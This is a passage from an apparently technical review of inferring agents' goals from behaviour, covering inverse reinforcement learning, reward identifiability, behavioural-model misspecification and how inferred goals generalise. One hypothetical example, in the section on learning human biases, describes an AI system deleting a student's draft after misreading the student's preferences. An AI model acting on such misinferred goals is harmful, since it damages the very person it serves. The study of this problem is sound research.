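An investigator with only one environment has to add an assumption to identify a single reward. Economists often use an *anchor action*, whose reward they take as known in every state. In the corridor, assuming that waiting earns nothing leaves only the sparse reward, because any shaping would change the reward for waiting by −0.1Φ(s). The behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined, and the anchor fixes that number. If the mouse in fact dislikes waiting, the method will still identify a single reward, but it will be the wrong one.

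Assuming that few transitions carry a reward can work in a similar way. Skalse and Abate point out that if only one transition has a reward, no two candidates differ by potential shaping. They add that the true reward must also belong to the class. If the true reward is probably sparse and the algorithm looks for sparse rewards, the guarantees for the sparse class hold with at least that probability. The assumption is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the system's goals are sparse, and that evidence must come from something other than the behaviour being interpreted.

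The two priors of Shehab and colleagues, few changes over time and few shared features, mainly address the ambiguity that arises when rewards can change at every step. The investigator can then choose a separate number for each state at each time. Requiring the reward to stay constant for long stretches ties many of these numbers together, and the result about deadlines suggests why this can greatly reduce the ambiguity. But neither prior distinguishes between the two rewards in the table, because both rewards stay constant over time and each needs only one feature.

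A rule that minimises the number of nonzero entries chooses the sparse reward, which has one, over the shaped reward, which has three. Other reasonable rules would choose the shaped reward. For example, its squared entries sum to 0.054, compared with 1 for the sparse reward, so a rule that minimises this sum would choose it. Belomestny and colleagues use a least-squares rule to obtain a unique reward, but they describe it as choosing a representative from the compatible rewards, without removing the ambiguity. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) likewise treat sparsity as a structural assumption that an investigator can build into the class of rewards.

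Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) object more directly to sparse rewards in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They write that the set of consistent rewards contains "degenerate or sparse rewards" that can't distinguish the demonstrators' behaviour from worse behaviour. This is a remark, not a theorem, and their only example is a reward that is the same for every state and action, which isn't really sparse in the sense of being zero almost everywhere.

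The claim is still right about some sparse rewards. Suppose a mouse enters a maze through a one-way door and then chooses between a room with cheese and an empty one. A single reward for passing through the door is as consistent with going to the empty room as with going to the cheese every time. The reward for reaching the end of the corridor has just as few nonzero entries but doesn't have this defect. The reward needs to fall on moves that distinguish good behaviour from bad, and we can't tell whether it does by counting zeros.

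Kim and colleagues suggest choosing the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline, such as a policy that moves at random. This excludes the constant reward and the reward for the door whenever another reward in the set separates the demonstrators from the baseline. But in their setup, rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1, so without other constraints the rule would choose a sparse reward, with all of it on a single state and action.

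They also narrow the set by combining demonstrators, each of whom may be far from optimal. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use just one portal. Under the recovered reward, the truly optimal behaviour fell short of the apparent best by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by only 0.043 with twenty. With a maximum entropy method, the shortfall barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. However, the investigator has to supply a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best, which may be hard to know for an animal or an AI system.

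### Knowing that there is a goal, but not which one

Cao and colleagues explain why many people want to find the specific reward behind a behaviour, not just any reward that fits it. They cite the economist Robert Lucas, who warned that patterns in past decisions may no longer hold when a new policy changes the conditions people face. Forecasting decisions under the new conditions requires knowing what people wanted.

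The proposals for measuring goal-directedness don't need to identify a single reward, so partial identifiability affects them surprisingly little. In the test of Orseau and colleagues, dividing a goal's prior weight among shaped versions of it leaves the probability of "agent" unchanged, just as dividing "cheese" into "cheddar" and "any cheese" did. MEG needs only one member of the class to predict well, so it isn't affected when several tie for best.

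Both answers depend on which class of rewards the investigator considers. The critics have a better point here, because the class determines whether behaviour such as the mouse's circling can look purposeful at all. Choosing one reward from the set afterwards doesn't change that. The investigator needs to justify the class independently of the behaviour, for example by knowing which features of the world the system can detect.

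For some purposes, it is enough to know that a system has a goal, without knowing which one. If a content recommender's behaviour is much easier to predict on the assumption that it pursues some function of users' preferences, that is sufficient reason to investigate. Predicting what a system will do next in a familiar setting doesn't require identifying its reward either, since every reward in the set gives the same forecast if the behavioural model is right. But an engineer deciding whether to leave the recommender running needs to know whether its goal is to make users more extreme or only more predictable, and both goals might fit the existing records equally well.

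Researchers could test how much the ambiguity matters in practice. They could train agents on known rewards, compute the set of rewards that fits each agent in one environment, and find the rewards in that set whose predictions differ most in environments people care about. If even those rewards nearly always predict the same behaviour, the remaining differences between them are mostly notational. If their predictions differ, researchers could run the agent in the environment where they differ most to see whether one more experiment resolves the ambiguity. They could also score the same agents using classes of rewards that exclude the training rewards, to see how much the goal-directedness scores depend on the class.

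## Whether behaviour can separate goals from errors

Partial identifiability is manageable if the investigator knows how a system turns its rewards into actions, but usually nobody does. A mouse that always runs past the cheese to the water may want water, or it may want cheese and have some defect that makes it overshoot. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no amount of behaviour can distinguish between explanations like these, and argues that preferring simple explanations doesn't help.

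### Any reward fits any policy

Let p be a behavioural model, which takes a reward function R and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) explains an observed policy π if

p(R) = π

For every reward function and every policy π, some behavioural model p satisfies this equation, because p can return π whatever the reward is. The mouse's behaviour is therefore compatible with wanting cheese, hating cheese or wanting to stand in a corner.

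The theorem holds even if the observer knows the whole policy, including what the system would do in every state, so watching for longer can't help. New environments can reduce the ambiguity that remains when the behavioural model is known, but not when the model is unknown, because p can specify separately what the system does in each one. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy a helper follows on the system's behalf, under some reward function that policy falls short of the best one by at least half as much as the worst possible choice could.

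Three explanations matter most, because anyone who knows π can write them down immediately:

| Explanation | Behavioural model | Reward function | What it means for the mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Always returns π | 0 everywhere | It has no goal and just makes these moves |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for others | It wants to make exactly these moves |
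| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for others | It wants to avoid exactly these moves and always fails |

The anti-greedy explanation reverses both parts of the greedy one, and any explanation can be reversed in the same way without changing the behaviour it predicts. If −p is the model that does with R what p would do with −R, then −p(−R) = p(R). For example, a mouse that skilfully seeks cheese behaves exactly like one that hates cheese and is perfectly bad at avoiding it.

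### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann argue against the natural response, which is to prefer the shortest explanation, measured by Kolmogorov complexity. Any pair that explains π also provides a program for π, which runs the behavioural model on the reward function, so the shortest program for π is at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation. A few more instructions turn that shortest program into any of the explanations in the table, so each of them is within a small number of bits, c, of the shortest explanation.

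An explanation that gives the agent no goal can reproduce its policy without listing a move for every square. On a floor of a thousand by a thousand squares, that list would take two million bits. Suppose that a planning program takes 500 bits and the position of the cheese takes 20. "It plans well and wants the cheese" then takes about 520 bits. The explanation without a goal can contain this one as a subroutine: "it makes the moves that a planner looking for the cheese would make, and wants nothing". That takes only c more bits. Both explanations predict the behaviour perfectly, so the data never change the odds between them.

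For a mouse like this one, the explanations are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann think the sensible explanation is longer for people, because it has to include a great deal of detail about human error. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to specify which choices count as mistakes, and judgements about that vary between cultures and even within one person. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this claim about people as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support. It seems plausible, but the case against simplicity doesn't depend on it, because the negated explanation is always about as short as the sensible one.

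The result depends on the programming language, because the constant that bounds the difference in program length between two languages can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible explanation and every other explanation is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to *c-reasonable* languages, in which converting any explanation into one of those in the table, or into its negation, adds at most c bits. Ordinary languages seem to qualify, since choosing the best action takes little more than a loop, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition and how small c must be is a matter of intuition. Designing a special language is still a poor way to escape the result, because an investigator would need to know which explanation was sensible in order to design a language that favoured it.

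Other measures of simplicity do no better. Penalising computing time does not disadvantage the indifferent explanation, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the behavioural model and the reward function to be about equally complex rules out all three explanations in the table, but still allows one that combines the indifferent explanation in half of the states with the greedy one in the other half.

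Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone who infers goals needs *normative assumptions*, assumptions about rewards or rationality that no one can derive from observation alone. People often agree about when someone has made a mistake, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

### What the definitions assume

The proposals for measuring goal-directedness avoid the theorem by fixing the behavioural model, or a narrow family of models, in advance. They also handle each explanation in the table separately. Orseau and colleagues treat the indifferent explanation, which is the device hypothesis, as an alternative to test. MacDermott and colleagues exclude the greedy explanation, which is Shah's copying function, by keeping the system's actions out of the utility function.

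MEG cannot rule out the negated explanation, because reversing the signs of both β and U leaves a soft-optimal policy unchanged. A mouse that reliably avoids the cheese therefore scores as highly as one that reliably seeks it. Requiring β to be positive would distinguish the two mice, but that means assuming that systems do at least as well as chance at getting what they want.

A weaker form of the problem affects the agent-or-device test, because the test averages over all error rates from 0 to 1. In a corridor where the mouse can only go left or right, six steps away from the cheese have a likelihood of 6!/7! = 1/7 if the cheese is its goal, the same as six steps towards it. On a floor with four directions and one best move at each step, six wrong moves are 3⁶ = 729 times less likely than six right ones, because the probability of an error is divided equally among three wrong moves at each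 step.

Fixing the behavioural model seems legitimate when the question is whether a system behaves like a fairly competent pursuer of some simple goal. The model is then part of what "goal-directed" means, and a system can still fail the test, as the circling triangle did. But if the investigator also uses the model to say which actions were mistakes, the choice of model already assumes the answer. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model in which this person wants cigarettes and occasionally lapses predicts their behaviour very well but misidentifies what they value.

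### How wrong can the model be?

No behavioural model is exactly right, so it matters how wrong a model can be before it leads to wrong goals. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that this differs greatly between the common models. An investigator who assumes soft-optimal behaviour will infer a reward function with the correct optimal policies as long as the system takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A mouse with a low, fixed error rate meets this condition even though it isn't soft-optimal. If the investigator instead assumes perfect optimality, the inference isn't robust to any error in that assumption.

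If the inferred reward must rank all policies correctly, and not just identify the best ones, fewer mistakes are harmless. For soft-optimal and maximum causal entropy behaviour, the only harmless mistake is a wrong value for how random the system is. This is convenient for MEG, which fits that value to the data.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error in an inferred reward function on a scale from 0, where the inferred and true reward functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. The paper proves that, for any behavioural model in which policies change continuously with rewards, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can produce an error arbitrarily close to 1.

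This can happen when a preference is very weak. Suppose a soft-optimal mouse with α = 10 values the left end of a corridor 0.001 more than the right end. It goes left 50.25% of the time. If it values the right end 0.001 more, it goes left 49.75% of the time. Misjudging the frequency by half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred preference. The error matters little here, because the mouse's MEG is only about 0.00001 nats and nobody would say it had a goal. The theorem describes the worst case and doesn't show how often large errors occur for systems with strong preferences.

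The results about discounting are more worrying. In the 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct rankings. But the 2024 paper proves that any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a distance of about 0.5 or more between the true and inferred rewards, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. The same is true of any error in the transition rule.

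Suppose a mouse has one chance to go through a one-way door. Going through earns 9, every step after that costs 1, and staying outside earns nothing. If the mouse's discount factor is 0.91, going through is worth

9 − 0.91/0.09 = −1.11

so it stays outside. An investigator who assumes a discount factor of 0.89 calculates that going through is worth 9 − 0.89/0.11 = 0.91. The investigator therefore rejects the true reward function and looks for one that makes the door less attractive. MEG for the true rewards is 0.69 with either discount factor, but with 0.89 the mouse appears to be doing as badly as possible. The evidence for a goal survives the mistake, while the direction of the goal is reversed.

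This example depends on a trade-off between an early gain and later costs. Skalse and Abate point out that if only one transition carries a reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best, so a wrong discount factor can be harmless.

### Building in known errors

Many human mistakes are systematic, so random noise describes them poorly. One example is *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days (3.44 against 3.23). A person who discounts like this will plan to wait for the $110, then take the $100 when day 30 arrives. With an ordinary discount factor γ, each extra day of waiting reduces a reward's value by the same proportion, so this reversal can't happen.

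Evans and colleagues simulate two kinds of hyperbolic discounter in a small town with a vegetarian café and two doughnut shops. The *naive* one sets out for the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in to temptation. The *sophisticated* one foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. The researchers put a prior on the agent's preferences, beliefs, type and strength of discounting, and amount of random noise, then infer all of these together.

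In the clearest test, a person eats doughnuts twice and reaches the café once, by the longer route. The model gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café. Without hyperbolic discounting, the model infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat the café trip as noise. So the option someone chooses most often may not be the one they value most.

When 50 people judged the same three trips, 54% inferred a preference for the café, with a margin of 7 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from an even split. The model's figure also depends on the prior, and rises if the prior makes large amounts of noise less probable. Other explanations can also fit, such as that the person on the longer route was heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. When people wrote explanations for single trips, their three most common explanations were also the three that the model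 rated highest. This suggests that the model's assumptions are close to those people share, but not that those assumptions are correct.

A known bias can even make goals easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a dangerous hole and two possible rewards. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from its choice. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which one it is.

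### Learning the errors from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, and assuming the wrong one can be harmful. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, underestimates the work, stays up late and misses the deadline. A model that attributes this to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. An AI system that relied on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

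They tried to learn the behavioural model itself, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way on similar maps. They also assumed that either the investigator knows the rewards for some tasks or the demonstrator is close to optimal. In the second case, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

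The tests used 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded squares and twelve simulated demonstrators, including short-sighted, overconfident and hyperbolic ones. Shah and colleagues planned optimally for the inferred rewards and measured the true reward this earned as a percentage of the maximum possible. The last column of the table shows how often each method predicted the perfect demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved. All the methods except the exact planner use the neural network.

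| Method | Reward earned, all demonstrators | Reward earned, perfect demonstrator | Actions predicted, perfect demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect optimality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume soft-optimal behaviour | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn the model from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn the model and rewards, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
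| Learn the model and rewards, without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Use an exact planner, with no learned model | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The fifth row comes close to demonstrating the impossibility theorem. Without the assumption that the demonstrator was nearly optimal, the network predicted actions better than any other method, even on new maps, but the rewards it recovered were practically worthless. The exact planner recovered this demonstrator's rewards best and predicted its actions worst. Several actions are often equally good, which lowers all the prediction scores. These results are strong evidence that predictive accuracy can't identify a goal if the behavioural model is free to fit anything.

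Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with an approximate network. Their average results favour learning somewhat more than this suggests. The exact planner does very well with a perfect demonstrator but earns only 8.7% with a soft-optimal one, and both successful learning methods beat it when results are averaged across all twelve demonstrators. But all the demonstrators were simulated, and most were close to optimal, as one of those methods assumes.

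### Plans that fail

Many failures come from planning too little rather than from choosing badly at each step. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches for a route until it has used up a random budget, follows the partial plan, then plans again. In one of the paper's mazes, an agent uses up its first key to get nearer to a blue gem without collecting the other keys it needs, so it never reaches the gem. A single search that ended too soon explains the failure, and the method correctly infers that the agent wanted the blue gem.

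Eight people judged the goals of agents on ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. The planning model's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with people's judgements, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that assumes independent errors in each action. On one path, the agent turned back to fetch a second key, which suggested that it wanted the blue gem and not the yellow one. The older method continued to favour the yellow gem because it treats undoing an earlier move as a fairly likely error.

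The planning model's advantage in accuracy is less clear. Three quarters of the way along a path in the gem maze, it ranked the right gem first in 74% of cases. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning did so in 80% of cases when it was given the paths in advance. Without them, its accuracy was 33%, the same as guessing among three gems. The planning model needed less computation than either version.

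The method also worked reasonably well when its assumptions were wrong. On paths from five people, it ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time in a block-stacking task. With simulated agents that planned differently from the model, its accuracy ranged from 43% to 90%. This suggests that Skalse and Abate's worst cases may be uncommon in practice. However, each test gave the method only three or five goals to choose from, always including the right one, and did not let it conclude that the agent had no goal.

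Agents also make mistakes because they are still learning. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who sees a learner's actions but not its rewards. The observer assumes only that the learner's average loss per step shrinks towards zero. In a task with one state, the observer can then guess that the learner's latest action is the best one, and the total loss from these guesses exceeds the bound on the learner's own loss by at most 1. But no method is guaranteed to recover the sizes of the rewards. A mouse that settles on the left lever may behave the same way whether the right lever is slightly worse or much worse.

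The sizes can be recovered if the learner is soft-optimal and its estimates of the rewards converge on the truth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues only conjecture a guarantee about finding the best action for such learners. In both cases, they assume that the important errors fade with experience. This is plausible for a mouse learning which lever to press, but not for the smoker, whose habit may never match the wish to quit.

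### Testing whether a mistake is a mistake

Looking inside a system might distinguish between explanations that fit its behaviour equally well. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and have calculated from the cards that Bob will probably lose. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is even better than hers. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call.

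The steps of the decision would distinguish the two procedures. One estimates the chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, whereas the other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. An investigator can use this evidence only if they know which internal quantity represents the chance of winning. That is fairly easy to find out in a program with labelled variables and much harder in a brain.

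Researchers could also test the assumptions on agents whose goals and limitations they know. They could build agents that plan for a particular reward but have a short planning horizon or an outdated map, and ask investigators who know neither the reward nor the limitation to identify the mistakes. Then they could lengthen the horizon or correct the map. If the mouse that ran past the cheese now stops at it, running past was probably a mistake. If it still goes to the water, it probably wants water.

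Success would show that researchers can reliably recover the rewards they built in by using one normative assumption, that systems get closer to their goals when their limitations are removed. It wouldn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the indifferent explanation can include the mouse's response to a new map. If several reasonable behavioural models led to the same goals in these tests, investigators could fairly safely simplify the problem by fixing one of them in advance. If small changes to the model often reversed the inferred goal, as in the one-way door example, they would need independent evidence about how a system plans before inferring its goal.

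## Whether an incomplete goal predicts behaviour in new situations

Even with a good behavioural model, a short goal that fits everything a system has done so far can fail to predict what it does next, because the new situation may involve things the goal leaves out. A full utility function is supposed to specify how much of one thing the system will give up for another, which gambles it will accept, and what it will choose in situations that have never come up, but a sparse reward may specify none of these.

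### A vase on the route

Suppose a robot gets 1 for reaching a goal and loses c for breaking a vase, with a discount factor of 0.9. Investigators watch it in a building with no vases. The robot takes the shortest route whether c is 0, 0.1 or 10, so a sparse reward of 1 at the goal fits its behaviour for every c. Investigators can't learn about c from the robot's mistakes either, because there is no vase to break. If there were vases nearby, they could learn something about c from how often the robot broke one by mistake.

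The robot then moves to a new building. A four-step route breaks a vase at the second step, and a clear route takes six steps:

Short route: 0.9³ − 0.9c = 0.729 − 0.9c

Clear route: 0.9⁵ = 0.590

The robot makes the detour only if c exceeds about 0.154. The sparse model in effect sets c to zero, so it always predicts that the robot will break the vase.

Knowing that the robot dislikes breaking vases isn't enough either, because its choice depends on how long the clear route is.

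| Clear route | Robot spares the vase if c is above |
|---|---|
| 6 steps | 0.154 |
| 8 steps | 0.279 |
| 10 steps | 0.380 |
| None | 0.810 |

In the last row, the robot would rather never reach the goal than break the vase. Someone who knows only that c lies between 0.30 and 0.35 can still predict the robot's choice in every row. So an incomplete goal can predict behaviour well if it includes the features that matter and the new situation isn't close to the point where the agent's choice would change.

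Risk raises a similar problem. Suppose one route is certain to break the vase, while another spares it but has a probability q of leaving the robot stuck. Without discounting, the robot takes the risky route if 1 − q > 1 − c, that is, if q < c. Robots with c = 0.1 and c = 0.6 both rank reaching the goal with the vase intact first and getting stuck last, but only the second will accept a 30% chance of getting stuck. Even knowing c isn't always enough to predict which gambles a robot will take. A reward for each step makes two breakages exactly twice as bad as one, but a utility function over whole histories could make the second breakage worse than the first. The robot would then avoid some gambles that the simpler reward makes acceptable.

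### Guessing the missing value

According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a reward function transfers to a changed environment better than a policy does, since even a slight change can make the policy unusable. For example, the robot's list of moves for the old building is useless in the new one. But investigators now need information about c, which they could not get from the old building.

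Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort the ways of choosing among rewards that fit the old behaviour into three groups. Suppose c is somewhere between 0 and 1, and an engineer wants a second robot to act as the first one would wish:

- A "best-case" method picks any reward that fits. If it picks the sparse one, the second robot breaks the vase.
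- A "worst-case" method minimises the largest possible loss. Breaking the vase could cost as much as 0.761 (if c is 1), while the detour costs at most 0.139, so the robot takes the detour.
- An "on-average" method weighs all the candidates. With equal weights this amounts to planning with c = 0.5, and the robot again takes the detour.

These are sensible ways to decide what the second robot should do, but caution is a poor guide to what the first robot will do. An investigator who thinks every c between 0 and 1 equally likely should predict a detour with a probability of 85%, and that figure comes entirely from the prior. Lazzati and Metelli also show that equal weights on rewards aren't neutral, because they make some policies more likely to be optimal than others, and they propose priors that remove this bias. (Xu and Rivera treat the same unevenness as evidence of a goal.)

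Measuring c is better. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose the environments in which to observe an expert. Demonstrations in a single environment leave parts of the reward unknown, such as its values in states that the expert can't reach there. Their algorithm first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn. Once it has a reasonable estimate of the reward, it repeatedly chooses the environment that would reveal most about the parts that are still uncertain. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. However, the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so it could find c only if someone had included broken vases among those features.

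The environments also have to differ enough, as Cao and colleagues warned. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a condition under which a reward that fits two experts also leads to optimal behaviour in a third environment. But Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that conditions that assume perfect knowledge of the experts' policies can mislead when demonstrations are limited. In their example, an agent moves between two states and earns a reward of 1 in the second. In both training environments its actions have little or no effect on where it goes next, so a reward with the opposite sign fits almost as well as the true one. In a third environment the agent can choose to stay in the second state, so the two rewards favour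 opposite actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that a reward learned from a single expert can still transfer when the way the environment works changes slightly.

### Simple scores in unfamiliar mazes

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested how trained neural networks generalise. Each agent learned to find one kind of object, such as a red cross, in 8-by-8 mazes, and most agents then trained on a second kind. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for any other move, so the rewards did not favour one unfamiliar object over another. Brown and Young then put 108 agents in mazes with two objects, running each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

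If one score per object can summarise an agent's choices, the probability of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. For example, an agent that chooses A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, should choose A over C 88% of the time. In 89.7% of the held-out pairs, scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

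This is encouraging for incomplete goals, since 24 scores specify far less than a full utility function. But Brown and Young fitted the scores to choices in the new mazes, so the result only shows that the agents chose consistently there. It doesn't show that their choices in the old mazes would have predicted those in the new ones. Brown and Young also tried the harder task of prediction, using a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. When they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. The most recent training goal alone was not enough to predict these preferences, because those from the first stage often survived the second. The experiments used one network design and one kind of task, and didn't test how much the agents would give up or risk to reach an object they preferred.

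### When the full utility function is not enough

Bellot and colleagues assume the observer has much more information than a sparse reward. The observer sees the utility of every outcome, the agent always chooses what it expects to be best, and the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions are exactly right in the environment where it learned. Their medical example showed that the agent's choice can still be impossible to predict after the environment changes.

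In that example, the AI's patients start taking a drug that sets their blood pressure to a fixed level. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart in advance. Types 1 and 4 already have blood pressure at that level, so the drug changes it only for the other three. The table shows which treatment, A or B, works for each type under each of the two disease models the AI might have learned.

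| Patient type | Without the drug, both models | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | B only | Neither | A only |
| 3 | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Neither | B only | A only |
| Success rate of A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Success rate of B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The models agree about every patient without the drug, which is why past records can't show which one the AI uses.

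Bellot and colleagues use the term *preference gap* for the difference between the success rates the AI expects from two treatments, and they calculate how low it could be. The records show what happens to patients who already have the right blood pressure. Among them, B always works and A works half the time. These patients are 40% of the total, so they contribute 0.2 to B's overall lead. The other 60% could all respond only to A once their blood pressure changes, or all respond only to B. B's lead over A could therefore be as low as 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and A's lead over B could be as low as −0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8. Both lower bounds are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

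To rule out a treatment, the observer needs an alternative that would still do better if every unknown response favoured the treatment and counted against the alternative. In this example, the lead the observer can establish from the records must be larger than the share of patients whose blood pressure the drug changes. With the same success rates, the observer could rule out A if more than two thirds of patients already had the right blood pressure. If half or fewer did, the observer could not rule out either treatment with any records.

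The observer can predict less if the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed and the observer doesn't know what. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer then can't rule out any choice the AI might make, whatever the records contain.

Even a complete utility function is therefore not enough to predict behaviour in new situations, and an approximate one leaves more uncertainty. Suppose the AI has its own definition of health, and the observer knows only that the AI counts at least 90% of official successes as successes. The lower bounds then fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. Errors in the AI's beliefs can also lower the bounds. When Bellot and colleagues allowed a modest mismatch between the AI's beliefs and the training environment, the original bounds became −0.55 and −0.88.

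These are worst cases over every possible model of the disease. A doctor who knows something about how the drugs work could rule out many of these models. Bellot and colleagues show that such knowledge and records from other environments both tighten the bounds.

Experimenters can also measure an agent's beliefs by changing its environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives an algorithm that mixes two conditions in which different choices are best and finds the proportion at which the agent changes its choice. Suppose A is known to lead B by 0.3 in one group of patients, and the AI must choose a treatment for someone who comes from the new-drug group with probability q and otherwise from the first group. If it switches from A to B at q = 0.6, it must expect B to lead by 0.3 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.2 in the new-drug group. The drawback is that someone has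 to observe the agent's choices under the new conditions, or at least under mixtures that include them.

### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues make this kind of change part of their definition of an agent in *Discovering Agents*, as a system that would act differently if its actions had different consequences. Their example is a mouse on ice that chooses to go left or right. It slips and goes the other way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability

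0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times in four, these figures swap. A mouse that wants the cheese should start choosing left once it has had enough trials to learn about the new ice. A device that always chooses right would get the same MEG as the mouse on the original ice, 0.69, but it would carry on choosing right.

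A further experiment can separate the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. Suppose the experimenters make the chance of getting cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse still adjusts to changes in the ice, it must care about its position for its own sake, but if it stops, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

The definition handles accidental success well. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues argue that the agent-or-device test could misclassify such a rock as an agent, because the test uses only a system's actual behaviour.

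The definition also excludes many things that people might call goal-directed. A thermostat isn't an agent by itself, because it would behave the same way if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for a cooler. Similarly, the process that trains a neural network is an agent, but the finished network generally isn't. This is a problem for predicting what a finished network will do, because it may face a new situation without retraining.

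Passing the test also reveals little about how a system makes trade-offs. If the robot starts taking the six-step detour when someone puts a vase in its way, it has adapted, but we learn only that c is above 0.154. The procedure's result also depends on which variables the model includes. If the investigators leave out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as the goal. The proof that the procedure correctly identifies agents and their goals assumes that agents choose optimally after every change, which a real mouse is unlikely to do.

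### Good scores that don't carry over

MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different MEG scores if they lead to different situations. Suppose a mouse chooses between two doors. The left door leads to a maze where only one sequence of ten moves, with four options each time, reaches the cheese. The right door leads to an empty room where the mouse also makes ten moves. Two mice would both go straight to the cheese in the maze and wander at random in the room, but the first chooses the left door and the second chooses the right. With respect to getting the cheese, the first mouse scores ln 2 + 10 ln 4 = 14.6. The second scores almost exactly zero, although it would behave just like the first in the maze.

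Recalculating MEG after a change can also hide a failed prediction, because it refits β. Suppose the robot's only decision in the new building is which route to take, and it always takes the detour. Its MEG with the sparse reward is 0.69, the highest possible, but only because the new β is negative, as if the robot were trying to reach the goal late. A fairer test keeps β from the old building. If that was 10, the sparse model gives the detour a probability of only 20%, so its average log-probability is ln 0.20 = −1.61, much worse than the −0.69 from guessing at random.

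MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring behaviour under interventions might distinguish true goals, which still predict behaviour accurately after a change, from spurious ones that happen to fit one set of situations. They leave this extension to future work.

### Testing whether an approximate goal is enough

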